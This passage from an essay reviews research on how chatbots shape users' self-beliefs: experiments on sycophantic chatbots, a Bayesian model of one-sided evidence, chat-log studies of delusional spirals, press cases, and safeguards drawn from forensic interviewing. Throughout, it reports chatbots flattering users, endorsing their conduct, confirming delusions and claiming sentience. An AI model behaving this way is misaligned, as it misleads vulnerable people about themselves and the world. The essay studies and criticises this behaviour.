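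In the first round, more confident people were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.17, but in later rounds there was no detectable relationship between confidence and accuracy. This is unusually good evidence that contact with an AI can make people's beliefs about themselves less accurate, although these beliefs were about skill at an unfamiliar task, not character.

Everyone worked with the AI in the second round, so practice may explain some of the increase in confidence. The effect was also weaker among participants who learned after each prediction whether they had been right. By the third round, their confidence was no longer clearly closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. People who ask a chatbot about their motives don't get that kind of feedback.

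### Agreeable chatbots

In other experiments, researchers made chatbots sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 3,285 people. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes the basic design. People gave their views on a divisive subject such as gun control and said how certain they were. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or one given no special instructions.

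After brief conversations with the sycophantic chatbots, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. They also rated themselves further above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy, even though the conversations were about politics. People may have taken a chatbot's agreement about gun control as a sign that they were intelligent.

A short chat about gun control can't make anyone more intelligent, and random assignment should produce groups of similar intelligence. If one group then rates itself higher than another, at least one group's ratings must be wrong on average. If the participants resemble the people they are comparing themselves with, they can't be better than average as a group, so the further their ratings rise above the middle, the larger the group's error. But we can't tell from this which individuals were wrong, because some of them really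 are more intelligent than most people.

The third experiment tested the effects of a sycophantic chatbot's facts and its validation separately. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, one-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on certainty, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment. Participants tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

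Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how people judge their own conduct. They first tested 11 leading models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, all by writers whom readers had voted to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

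In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, those who received endorsement rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum and read a single reply. The effect on how right they felt was larger, at 2.0 points in one experiment and 1.5 in the other.

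Telling people that a reply came from a human rather than an AI made no clear difference to this effect, and neither did a warmer style. The effect was stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "fair" or "honest".

People in the live chats judged episodes from their own past, which is closer to what Dana did than rating traits on a slider. But no group received a neutral reply, because the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The one-point difference could therefore mean that endorsement made people surer of themselves, that disapproval made them doubt themselves, or both. Nobody heard the other side of these conflicts, so some participants who felt they were in the right may have been right. The Reddit dilemmas came with an outside verdict, but participants in that experiment only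 imagined that the conduct was theirs.

A more recent study gives some reason to think that disagreement matters more than extra flattery. In Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same OpenAI model. One was instructed to be objective, one mildly sycophantic and one strongly sycophantic, while the ordinary version had no such instructions. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no clear difference between versions. Average confidence rose across the study, and the version didn't clearly affect that change either. But confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% of those with the ordinary one.

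In separate tests, the ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views more than 70% of the time, which may be why making it more sycophantic had so little additional effect. The study had only about 50 people per version, so it could also have missed modest effects. It measured opinions about policy, which people may hold more firmly than their theories about why they turned down a job.

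### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even someone with no vanity, so these effects need not come from vanity. The user in their model follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs. She multiplies the probability she previously gave each hypothesis by how likely the new evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

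The user starts with some evidence, $d_0$, and settles on a hypothesis, $h^*$, which she tells the chatbot. The chatbot supplies a new piece of evidence, $d_1$, and she updates her belief in every hypothesis $h$:

$$p(h \mid d_0, d_1) \propto p(d_1 \mid h)\, p(h \mid d_0)$$

If the chatbot draws its evidence fairly from the world, then over many exchanges the user will come to favour the hypothesis that best predicts what really happens. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws evidence that would be typical if $h^*$ were true. The user's only mistake is to treat this evidence as a fair sample, but as it accumulates, she becomes more and more certain of $h^*$, whether or not it is true.

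The model also predicts that, averaged over all the hypotheses users might bring and all the evidence they might receive, each hypothesis is exactly as probable after the conversation as before it. This is because the probability that the chatbot supplies a given piece of evidence equals the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel and leave the original probabilities. For example, if 50 people in Dana's position suspect that their father was the reason and another 50 suspect the commute, all 100 will be much surer of their own theory after talking to the chatbot, but there will still be 50 on each side.

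Suppose Dana thinks the two motives are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. She mentions the theory that she fears outdoing her father, and the chatbot helps her find three memories that fit it: she once let a colleague present her work, she never applied for a team-lead post, and she hid a good exam result from her father. If each memory is twice as likely under this theory as under the other motive, the odds rise to 2 to 1, then 4 to 1, then 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89%.

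She and the chatbot picked the three memories because they fit, so this would be correct only if they had also been a fair sample of her life, each adding something new. She should instead ask how likely a search for signs of this fear was to turn up three memories. If almost anyone's life would supply them, the search would have succeeded whatever her motive was, and the odds should stay at 1 to 1. A search for memories of hating traffic might also have turned up three and left her 89% sure that the commute was her reason. This could happen even if all the memories were accurate and the chatbot said nothing false.

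Batista and Griffiths tested their model with a version of a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1960. They showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants typed a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which rules it out.

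| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

With no special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as when researchers told it to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule about five times as often. In a fifth group, researchers instructed the chatbot to praise people's thinking but not to choose any particular kind of sequence, and 11.8% of that group found the rule. Praise was not obviously worse than the chatbot's ordinary behaviour, which fits the finding that one-sided facts make people certain more than validation does.

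People who saw confirming sequences differed clearly in confidence from people who saw contradicting ones, but the difference in how often the two groups found the rule could have been due to chance. People who saw random sequences were the most likely to leave before giving a final rating, so the average fall of 56.8 points may be somewhat inaccurate.

The puzzle has a known answer, and one well-chosen sequence can expose a wrong guess, as 2-8-14 does for "increases by 2". Dana can't ask for a random sample of her past, and no single memory would rule out her father. The model also describes how a chatbot strengthens a hypothesis the user already has. Dana's hypothesis first came from the chatbot, but once she had adopted it and started looking for memories that fit, the same process could strengthen it.

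### Misjudging why one followed advice

None of the experiments so far measured a belief about a motive. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, came closer by studying why people follow a chatbot's moral advice. In May 2023, they gave 1,269 people one of the dilemmas BIT later used, about whether to push a man to his death to save five others. Before answering, participants read advice for or against pushing him, either with or without ChatGPT's argument for it. The researchers told some that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor.

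The advice had a large effect. When ChatGPT gave an argument, 70% of participants thought it right to push the man if the advice was in favour, and 27% if it was against. When it gave no argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. The advice influenced people about as much without reasons as with them, and the results for the moral advisor were similar.

Afterwards, participants rated the adviser's moral authority and the plausibility of the advice from 0 to 6. Among people who had followed advice that came with an argument, those who thought ChatGPT had given it rated the adviser's authority lower than those who thought a moral advisor had (2.79 compared with 3.19), but they rated the same, identically worded advice as more plausible (4.31 compared with 3.79). Krügel and colleagues infer that people accept advice to get out of a painful dilemma, and then need a respectable reason for having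 accepted it. On this account, people credit a chatbot's argument because they can't point to its moral authority.

If so, these people are wrong about their own motive. They think good reasoning persuaded them, but they would have followed the recommendation without it. Dana could make the same mistake if she accepted the theory about her father because it brought her relief, and later remembered accepting it because it made sense.

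However, the researchers never asked participants why they had followed the advice, and a participant can find advice plausible without believing that its plausibility persuaded her. The higher ratings could also have arisen without self-deception. They come only from people who followed the advice, and people who distrust chatbots may follow one only when its advice seems especially plausible, which would raise the average. But roughly as many people followed ChatGPT as followed the moral advisor, which we wouldn't expect if ChatGPT's advice had to meet a higher standard.

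The group percentages also can't rule out that the argument persuaded some of the people who read it. Similar people who saw only the recommendation may have followed it out of relief. So a participant who said "the argument convinced me" could have been right.

### A direct test

In a direct test, a chatbot would suggest a motive that researchers know to be false. None of the experiments described here did this. Researchers would first have to know what drove people's decisions. They could find this out with Morris and colleagues' method, at least for repeated choices such as those between homes.

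A few days after making their choices, participants would discuss them with a chatbot. It would tell a random third that quiet streets seemed to have guided their choices, even though the estimates showed that traffic had hardly mattered to them. It could support this with three of their real choices that happened to fit. It would tell another third which attribute had mattered most to them, and would discuss the choices with the rest without suggesting a motive.

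A week later, an interviewer who didn't know what the chatbot had said would ask everyone what had guided their choices and how sure they were. If the first group confidently named traffic much more often than the third, the chatbot would have implanted a false belief about their motives. Comparing the first two groups would show whether people accept a true explanation more readily than a false one. If they didn't, a person's agreement with a chatbot's explanation would be poor evidence that the explanation was right.

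Participants would then make another 100 choices. If quiet streets now mattered to them, the chatbot's claim would have become true of their current preferences but would still be false of their original choices. The researchers would have to tell participants the truth at the end and check that the correction worked, because Valins's experiment suggests it might not.

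## Evidence from chat logs, surveys and case reports

Nobody seems to have run that test, but researchers, clinicians and journalists can study records of some conversations people have had with chatbots about themselves. These records cover real problems and sometimes months of conversation, which none of the experiments did. But nobody randomly assigned these users to different chatbots, and researchers rarely know what was true of them beforehand.

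### How often people talk to chatbots about themselves

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a large sample of ChatGPT conversations and found that self-expression made up a relatively small share. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts messages about relationships and personal reflection at 1.9%. OpenAI's researchers called this share "fairly small", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*. At 2.5 billion messages a day, it would be about 48 million messages.

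Other categories may also include some conversations like Dana's. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* divides messages into asking (49%), doing (40%) and expressing (11%), and most personal reflection falls under expressing. But Dana wanted an answer, so her question would probably count as asking, as would requests for recipes.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, involve emotional support, advice or companionship. This figure is a share of conversations and covers a broader category, so it doesn't show that people confide in Claude more than in ChatGPT.

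Surveys give higher figures than message counts because they count people. Someone who asks about recipes every day and about her marriage once a year hardly affects the message counts, but she may well say yes in a survey. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 10% of American adults, and 20% of those under 30, said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Moore and colleagues cite another national survey in which 24% of adults said they had used chatbots for mental health.

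The figures are higher still among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers couldn't tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, AI had affected their social lives, or something else explained both. The advice could also have been on any subject. None of these studies counted how many people ask a chatbot to explain their own behaviour, so we know only that chatbots often have an opportunity to implant false self-knowledge.

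### Nineteen people who reported harm

Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, according to them or their families. Some answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and journalists referred others. The rest came through the Human Line Project, an organisation for people emotionally harmed by AI. The researchers left out logs that weren't in English or were hard to process. They also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, which is why all 19 users had apparent delusions.

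The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to code by hand. The researchers read samples and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing isolation or claiming to be sentient. They then had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, score each message against the codes, using the three messages before it as context. To check the model's accuracy, they took 560 messages, half flagged by the model and half picked at random. The model's labels matched the majority of three human raters 77.9% of the time. Agreement was barely better than chance for one code, whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

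According to this coding, the chatbots restated what the user had said in 36.3% of their messages. In 37.5%, they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One told a user that "the architectural shift you've just articulated" was the kind of thing that becomes a multibillion-dollar invention. The researchers often saw the two together. A chatbot would rephrase and extend a user's remark, and tell the user that they were unique and that the idea had huge implications.

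Restating what someone has said can be a good way to check understanding, but it becomes a problem when the restatement goes further than the original. If Dana typed that she sometimes lets colleagues take the credit, and the chatbot replied that she had spent her life making herself small, she might read this as a summary of her own words and accept a much larger claim without noticing that the chatbot had added anything.

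Only some of the users' false beliefs were about themselves. Nine logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as one about faster-than-light travel, nine contained discussions of AI sentience, and three users felt someone was watching them. These are mainly beliefs about the world. But four users thought they had supernatural powers, and one wrote at length as a prophet who would unite the figures of several religions. The distinction isn't always clear, because someone who wrongly thinks he has overturned physics is also wrong about his own abilities.

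The coding didn't separate the two kinds of belief, and it counted a message as delusional only if the message endorsed something implausible by ordinary standards. Dana's belief would never qualify, because people do hold back for fear of outdoing a parent. This kind of coding can therefore detect false beliefs about oneself only when they are odd enough for an outsider to recognise as false, and most false beliefs about motives probably aren't.

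### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary users rather than people who had reported harm. They analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, using automated tools to protect users' privacy. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic.

The researchers looked for three ways in which a conversation could "disempower" someone. In reality distortion, the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. In value judgment distortion, the user leaves moral judgments to the AI, for example by asking whether she is a good person. In action distortion, the user hands over personal decisions or has the AI write messages that express her feelings. The researchers rated the potential for each as none, mild, moderate or severe, since they usually couldn't see what happened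 to the user afterwards.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The rates for the other two kinds were lower. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

In the moderate and severe cases of reality distortion, the researchers found that Claude's most common failing was to agree with what the user already thought, followed by giving precise answers to questions that nobody could answer precisely. It rarely made up facts, but it did make some confident diagnoses, such as that a person was clearly a narcissist. The conversations most often concerned what other people thought or felt, but many concerned the user's own identity or abilities. In one group of conversations, users said they were prophets, shamans or divine beings,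 and Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "you're not crazy".

#### Signs that users had changed their minds

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, saying things like "you've opened my eyes". Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. The researchers' examples mostly involve beliefs about the world or other people, concerning surveillance, fraud, AI consciousness or someone's hidden love.

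Signs of action distortion appeared in 0.018% of conversations. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said "it wasn't me". They had apparently noticed that the AI's words didn't express what they felt, which is the opposite of accepting a false account of oneself. But they could also be wrong, because someone who is ashamed of having been furious may find it easier to believe that the anger came from the chatbot.

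The researchers found no conversations in which a user had clearly made a value judgment that went against her own values. They could detect this only if the user said so in the same conversation, so they don't take the result as evidence that it never happens. If Claude wrongly persuaded a user that she had always valued her career above her family, she would believe it and have no reason to complain.

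User ratings don't reliably expose the problem either. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with signs that the user had adopted a false belief got a higher share of positive ratings than average. These users apparently didn't feel misled, just as Cheng and colleagues' participants often thought sycophantic chatbots were fair.

#### How far to trust the rates

Claude models screened and rated the conversations. The researchers report that more than 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of a human's rating. But the scale has only four levels, and by this measure "moderate" and "severe" count as a match. The initial screening also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

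Sharma and colleagues think their rates for actual harm are probably too low, because people seldom return to a chatbot to report that it misled them. That is reasonable, but false positives could also substantially inflate the rate of something this rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 in every 2,000 harmless conversations, those errors alone would produce a rate of about 0.05%. The researchers warn against treating the figures as precise.

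A classifier also can't determine from a transcript whether a belief is false, for example whether a user is wrong to think her colleagues are plotting against her.

### Cases in the press

Journalists can describe what happened to a person before and after the conversations, which a classifier applied to a single chat can't do. In May 2025, Rolling Stone reported that a man told his former wife that AI had helped him recover a repressed memory of a babysitter trying to drown him when he was a toddler. This is the reported case most similar to the memory experiments, because the belief is about his own past and he seems to have credited a chatbot with revealing it.

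But the account comes from his former wife, who is recalling what he said about his conversations. "Helped him recover" could mean that the chatbot suggested the event, that it asked him to imagine his early childhood, or that he mentioned an old suspicion and it agreed. There is no public transcript, and even Sara's case was hard to interpret with her therapy sessions on video. There is also no independent evidence about the babysitter. Adults rarely remember anything from when they were toddlers, which is a reason to doubt the memory but doesn't prove that nothing happened. The report is good evidence that a man may have acquired a startling belief about his childhood with a chatbot's help, but not that the belief was false.

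In February 2026, NPR reported on Micky Small, a screenwriter who had been using ChatGPT to work on her scripts. By her account, it told her that she had lived previous lives and would meet her soulmate at a particular place and time. She went, but nobody came. It then gave her another place and time, and nobody came then either.

Here the person herself describes what happened, and she came to see that the chatbot had misled her. It had made claims about the world, such as the promised meetings, and claims about who she was, such as her previous lives. She could check whether the meetings happened by turning up, but she had no similar way to test the claims about previous lives. A person can therefore go on believing a chatbot's false claims about her after its predictions fail, unless those failures lead her to doubt everything else it told her.

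In 2025, Futurism reported on people who had become obsessed with ChatGPT. It described chats in which ChatGPT's memory feature carried delusional narratives into new sessions and wove in real details, such as the names of the user's friends and relatives. Many of these narratives were about conspiracies or gods, not the user's character, but the same feature could repeat a theory about a user's motives to her weeks later, as in the example of the saved note about Dana. To find out whether carrying these narratives over made people believe them more, researchers would have to compare similar users with the feature switched on and off.

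### Delusions shared with a chatbot

Psychiatrists call it *folie à deux* when two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. *Technological folie à deux* proposes that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues are mocking him and tells a chatbot, which says that his concern makes sense. He becomes surer and describes the mockery in stronger terms. The chatbot bases its next reply on the whole conversation, including these messages, so it is likely to support his suspicion more strongly, and he takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider.

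The chatbot doesn't have to believe anything for this to work. It is also easier to redirect than a human partner, because a user who dislikes its answers can tell it to behave differently or open a new chat.

The researchers illustrated the idea with 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Over ten turns, each made the other more paranoid. This is some evidence of how the model adapts to what it reads, but it shows little about people, because none took part. Two of the researchers, who work in British mental health clinics, also say they have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis or mania, but they don't say in how many.

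People with psychosis may be at particular risk because they tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence. Socially anxious people might prefer chatbots to human company because a chatbot can't reject them, and so lose the friends who would have questioned their ideas. A user may not have to feel attached to the chatbot to be influenced by it. In a study of general knowledge questions, people's beliefs shifted more if they thought a chatbot was intelligent, while thinking it was conscious mattered less. If that also applies to beliefs about oneself, Dana could be influenced without feeling any affection for the chatbot.

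#### Who influences whom

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for this feedback loop in the logs of the same 19 people. Their model estimates the probability, $p$, that a user's next message will endorse a delusion:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_c z_c + \beta_u z_u$$

Here $\alpha$ is the user's starting tendency, $z_c$ is a running total of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, with older messages counting for less, and $z_u$ is the same total for the user's messages. The two $\beta$ values are the strength of each influence. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages.

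The researchers then removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, and the model's predictions became clearly worse. This counts against the idea that chatbots only echoed delusions that would have developed the same way without them.

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's replies, but this effect faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but faded more slowly, and after about two turns it was the stronger of the two. The chatbot's effect on itself was the largest overall. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional. Each of the other influences raised the odds of a delusional message by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5.

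So a chatbot may sustain a false idea by staying consistent with what it has already written, as well as by agreeing with the user. The theory about Dana's father would have been part of the conversation as soon as the chatbot proposed it, so later answers could treat it as established even if she replied only "maybe".

The model shows that a chatbot's earlier messages help to predict the user's later ones, but not that they caused them. If a user became manic during an evening, he might send more and more delusional messages and draw more from the chatbot, and some of this could appear in the model as influence. The coding also recorded only whether each message endorsed a delusion, not which one. If a chatbot claimed to be conscious and the user then announced a discovery in physics, the model would count both as the same kind of event. Mehta and colleagues say that an experiment would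 be the best test, but trying to induce delusions in people would be unethical.

### Frequency, cause and what came first

The Claude study reports rates per conversation, which can't be converted directly into the share of people affected. Suppose someone has 200 conversations a year, with a 0.048% chance of adopting a distorted belief in each. Their chance of doing so at least once would be about 9%. But if a small number of troubled users account for most of the cases, the share of people affected would be far smaller. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they can't tell which is closer to the truth. The rate also covers all kinds of distorted belief, not only those about oneself, and would miss most of the plausible ones.

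Clinical records describe people who are already unwell. Moore and colleagues mention that Olsen and others reviewed psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients whose notes indicated that a chatbot may have harmed them. This confirms that clinicians are seeing such cases, but not that these patients would have been well without the chatbot.

People worked technology into their delusions long before chatbots existed. A psychiatric paper from 1919 described patients who believed that a machine was influencing them through invisible wires. Radio and television later featured in many delusions without necessarily causing them. A chatbot differs because it replies to the user, and its replies can support the delusion. But Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting people's delusions often doesn't help, so a reply that endorses a delusion doesn't show that the user would have been better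 off with a different one.

The cause of less extreme beliefs may be even harder to establish, because people also pick up explanations of themselves from friends and reading, which chat logs don't record.

It is sometimes easier to tell which came first, because messages are in order and a researcher can look for the first one that contains the idea. Moore and colleagues describe a participant who started by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. The log makes it fairly clear that this belief developed during the conversations. But the belief was about the chatbot, and researchers would need a similar sequence for a belief about the user.

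Even a complete chat log contains nothing from before the conversation began. Old diaries, emails or messages to friends could show whether the person already held the belief, but the studies of chat logs relied mainly on the chats themselves. If Dana scrolled back through her conversation, she would find that the chatbot was the first to write that she feared outdoing her father. But she would also find that she had brought up his thirty years in the same junior post before the chatbot said anything about him, and the log wouldn't show why she did.

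## Safeguards in design, company policy and law

When Dana mentioned her father's thirty years in the same post, the chatbot offered a theory when it could have asked her to say more. People who interview witnesses have rules against suggesting explanations in this way, and those rules have better evidence behind them than any safeguard designed for chatbots.

### Questions before suggestions

In several notorious child abuse cases in the United States, Norway, New Zealand and Britain, interviewers' questions appear to have contaminated the children's testimony. Researchers at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD) responded by writing a script for interviewers. *A structured forensic interview protocol improves the quality and informativeness* (Lamb, Orbach and colleagues, 2007) describes this script and reviews the research on it.

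The interviewer first tells the child that "I don't know" and "I don't remember" are acceptable answers, and asks the child to correct her if she gets something wrong. The child then practises by describing a recent, neutral event in detail. On the event under investigation, the interviewer starts with the most open request she can make and becomes more specific only when open requests produce no more information. The table lists the types of prompt from most to least preferred, with examples for Dana.

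| Type of prompt | What it does | Example for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Asks for an account without supplying any content | "Tell me about the day you turned it down." |
| Cued invitation | Asks for more about something the person has mentioned | "You mentioned your father's job. Tell me more about that." |
| Directive question | Asks for a particular detail of something the person has mentioned | "When did you turn the job down?" |
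| Option-posing question | Introduces something new for the person to confirm or deny | "Were you afraid when you read the offer?" |
| Suggestive prompt | Assumes something new or implies that one answer is right | "You were afraid of outdoing him, weren't you?" |

Option-posing questions come late because they introduce the interviewer's ideas, which may then turn up in the rest of the interview. The script strongly discourages suggestive prompts, which are at the bottom of the table, but Dana's chatbot started with them.

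Interviewers may make a statement such as "So he hit you" to a child only if the child has just said it. The chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs restated users' messages but often extended them and made them grander. A developer could adopt the interviewers' rule and let a chatbot restate a message only if the restatement adds nothing.

In field studies in four countries, interviewers who followed the NICHD interview script used at least three times as many open prompts and about half as many option-posing and suggestive ones. Investigators seldom know what really happened in real cases, so accuracy is easier to check with staged events. For *The NICHD investigative interview protocol*, Brown, Lamb and colleagues (2013) interviewed 128 children aged five to seven about an event staged four to six weeks earlier. Open invitations produced more detailed answers than directive questions did,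 and the answers were no less accurate.

Lamb and colleagues report that even extensively trained interviewers kept using few open prompts, often while believing they were following the recommendations. The script helped because it gave them wording and an order to follow. Even with the script, about a quarter of the details came from option-posing and suggestive prompts. A company that only tells its chatbot to avoid leading questions may therefore find that it still asks them.

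### Support that doesn't depend on the answer

Interviewers can also influence people by how they react to answers. In *Allegations of wrongdoing*, Garven, Wood and Malpass (2000) studied techniques from the McMartin Preschool case, an abuse investigation in California. They interviewed 120 children aged five to seven about a visitor to their classroom. Children whose answers the interviewers reinforced, for example with praise, made false allegations 35% of the time, compared with 12% in the control group. For questions about fantastic events, such as leaving school in a helicopter, the rates were 52% and 5%. The children repeated the allegations in a second interview, even though the reinforcement had stopped.

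This is clearer evidence about praise than Chan and colleagues' study, in which the agreeing chatbot also repeated and elaborated on the false details. But the participants here were small children, who are often easier to mislead than adults, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how much praise would affect Dana.

Interviewers can be warm and still avoid this problem. According to *International perspective on guidelines and policies for child custody and child maltreatment*, most interview guidelines recommend support that doesn't depend on what the child says. Whether Dana goes on to blame her father or the commute, a chatbot could tell her that it is hard to revisit a decision her partner didn't understand. It shouldn't single out one answer as very revealing.

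### Helping adults remember

Police forces often use the cognitive interview with adult witnesses. *The effect of response modality on witness statements* lists its four original techniques: the witness reports everything, mentally returns to the scene, recounts events in a different order, and describes them from another perspective. Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010) pooled 25 years of research in *The Cognitive Interview* and found that the method produced many more correct details than other interviews and slightly more errors. Witnesses made up details at about the same rate.

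Petitmengin's interview about choices also asks people to return mentally to the moment they chose. A chatbot that tried this with Dana should probably let her decide what to picture. Dando, Dando and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Witnesses and Victims to Invoke Episodic Retrieval Mode*, found that people remembered more when they created their own reminders than when an interviewer guided them back to the scene. Telling Dana to picture her father's face would also hint at an answer.

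Changing perspective seems poorly suited to questions about motives. A witness to a robbery can try to work out what someone across the street would have seen. But if Dana describes her refusal as her father would have seen it, she is imagining his thoughts, and she may later mistake what she imagined for a memory.

All these rules are meant to help people report events. They reduce the risk that an interviewer puts an idea in someone's head, but Dana could still answer an open question with a mistaken theory of her own, much as the women in the poster study settled on reasons that were easy to put into words.

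### A language model as interviewer

*Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a chatbot questions children. The researchers showed 78 children aged six to eight a short video of a man and a child interacting. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, then questioned 40 of the children, and untrained university students questioned the other 38. An assistant typed each child's answers into ChatGPT and read its questions aloud over a video call. The researchers told both ChatGPT and the students to find out what had happened and to "try to always use open questions".

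| | ChatGPT | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 10.9 | 23.0 |
| Share of questions of a recommended type | 29% | 27% |
| Share of closed questions | 63% | 58% |
| Different correct details per child | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| False details per child | 2.1 | 3.5 |

ChatGPT asked fewer irrelevant and repeated questions than the student interviewers, but the two didn't differ reliably in their shares of recommended and closed questions, or in how many different correct details they elicited. ChatGPT needed fewer questions to get those details. It also elicited fewer false details in total (an average of 1.7, compared with 2.8 for the students), but not reliably fewer per question. Counting repetitions, about 88% of the details children gave were correct with ChatGPT and 87% with the students. ChatGPT also tended to stop too soon, and children in both groups reported only about a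 tenth of what the video contained.

Nearly all of ChatGPT's recommended questions were directive, such as what the people had photographed. Only one of its 435 questions was fully open, and only 27 of the students' 872 were. The instruction to ask open questions evidently had little effect on either.

The study gives surprisingly weak support for the rules themselves. Recommended questions produced more correct details than other questions, but also more incorrect ones. The averages imply that about 90% of details were correct after recommended questions and 89% after the others. Perhaps the type of question made little difference to accuracy because the children had only just watched the video and nobody was trying to mislead them.

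The researchers describe the assignment as random, but a child got a student interviewer if a student had booked the same time slot, and ChatGPT otherwise. GPT-3.5 is also a very old model now, and it did not have the NICHD script. A current model with the full script might do much better, and researchers could test that cheaply.

### Warnings and corrections

Many chatbots display a warning that they make mistakes. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT's version, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In two experiments with 1,223 American adults, most participants read a misleading article that ChatGPT had helped to write. It defended trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. The participants then rated statements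 about the subject, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had read something harmless.

The disclaimer did not detectably change the article's influence. Another group first read a longer explanation of why AI produces biased and invented claims. These people trusted AI less in general, but the article influenced them about as much as it influenced everyone else. A second experiment, with a more detailed explanation, gave a similar result.

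Some participants in the second experiment instead read a correction after the article. They learned that a fact-check had found some of the arguments misleading, and they read a summary of the main criticisms of the theory. This reduced the article's influence, but the correction alone wasn't reliably better than the explanation alone. When participants received both, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between their answers and the comparison group's, though the article may still have had some influence.

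Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who had read the explanation were suspicious but didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. Similarly, Dana could read under the chat box that chatbots make mistakes and still not know whether the theory about her father is one of them. She is also unlikely to get a correction, because a fact-checker can't look up why she refused a job the way they could look up what happened after a tax cut.

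The chatbot could still tell her that it based the theory on one remark about her father, and that it might have said something similar to anyone who mentioned a parent. This would show her how little evidence supported the theory, though not that it was false. Nobody seems to have tested whether such an explanation works better than a general warning.

AI labels can backfire. The Debrief describes an experiment in which labelling science posts as AI-generated made false posts more credible and true ones less so. A label that identifies only the source of a claim leaves people to decide what that implies, and some think a machine is more objective than a person.

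### Checking against a record

Another safeguard is to have people check what an AI has written. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report on it. Some of them received a report that contained errors. The errors impaired their memory of the incident and changed how they judged it, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

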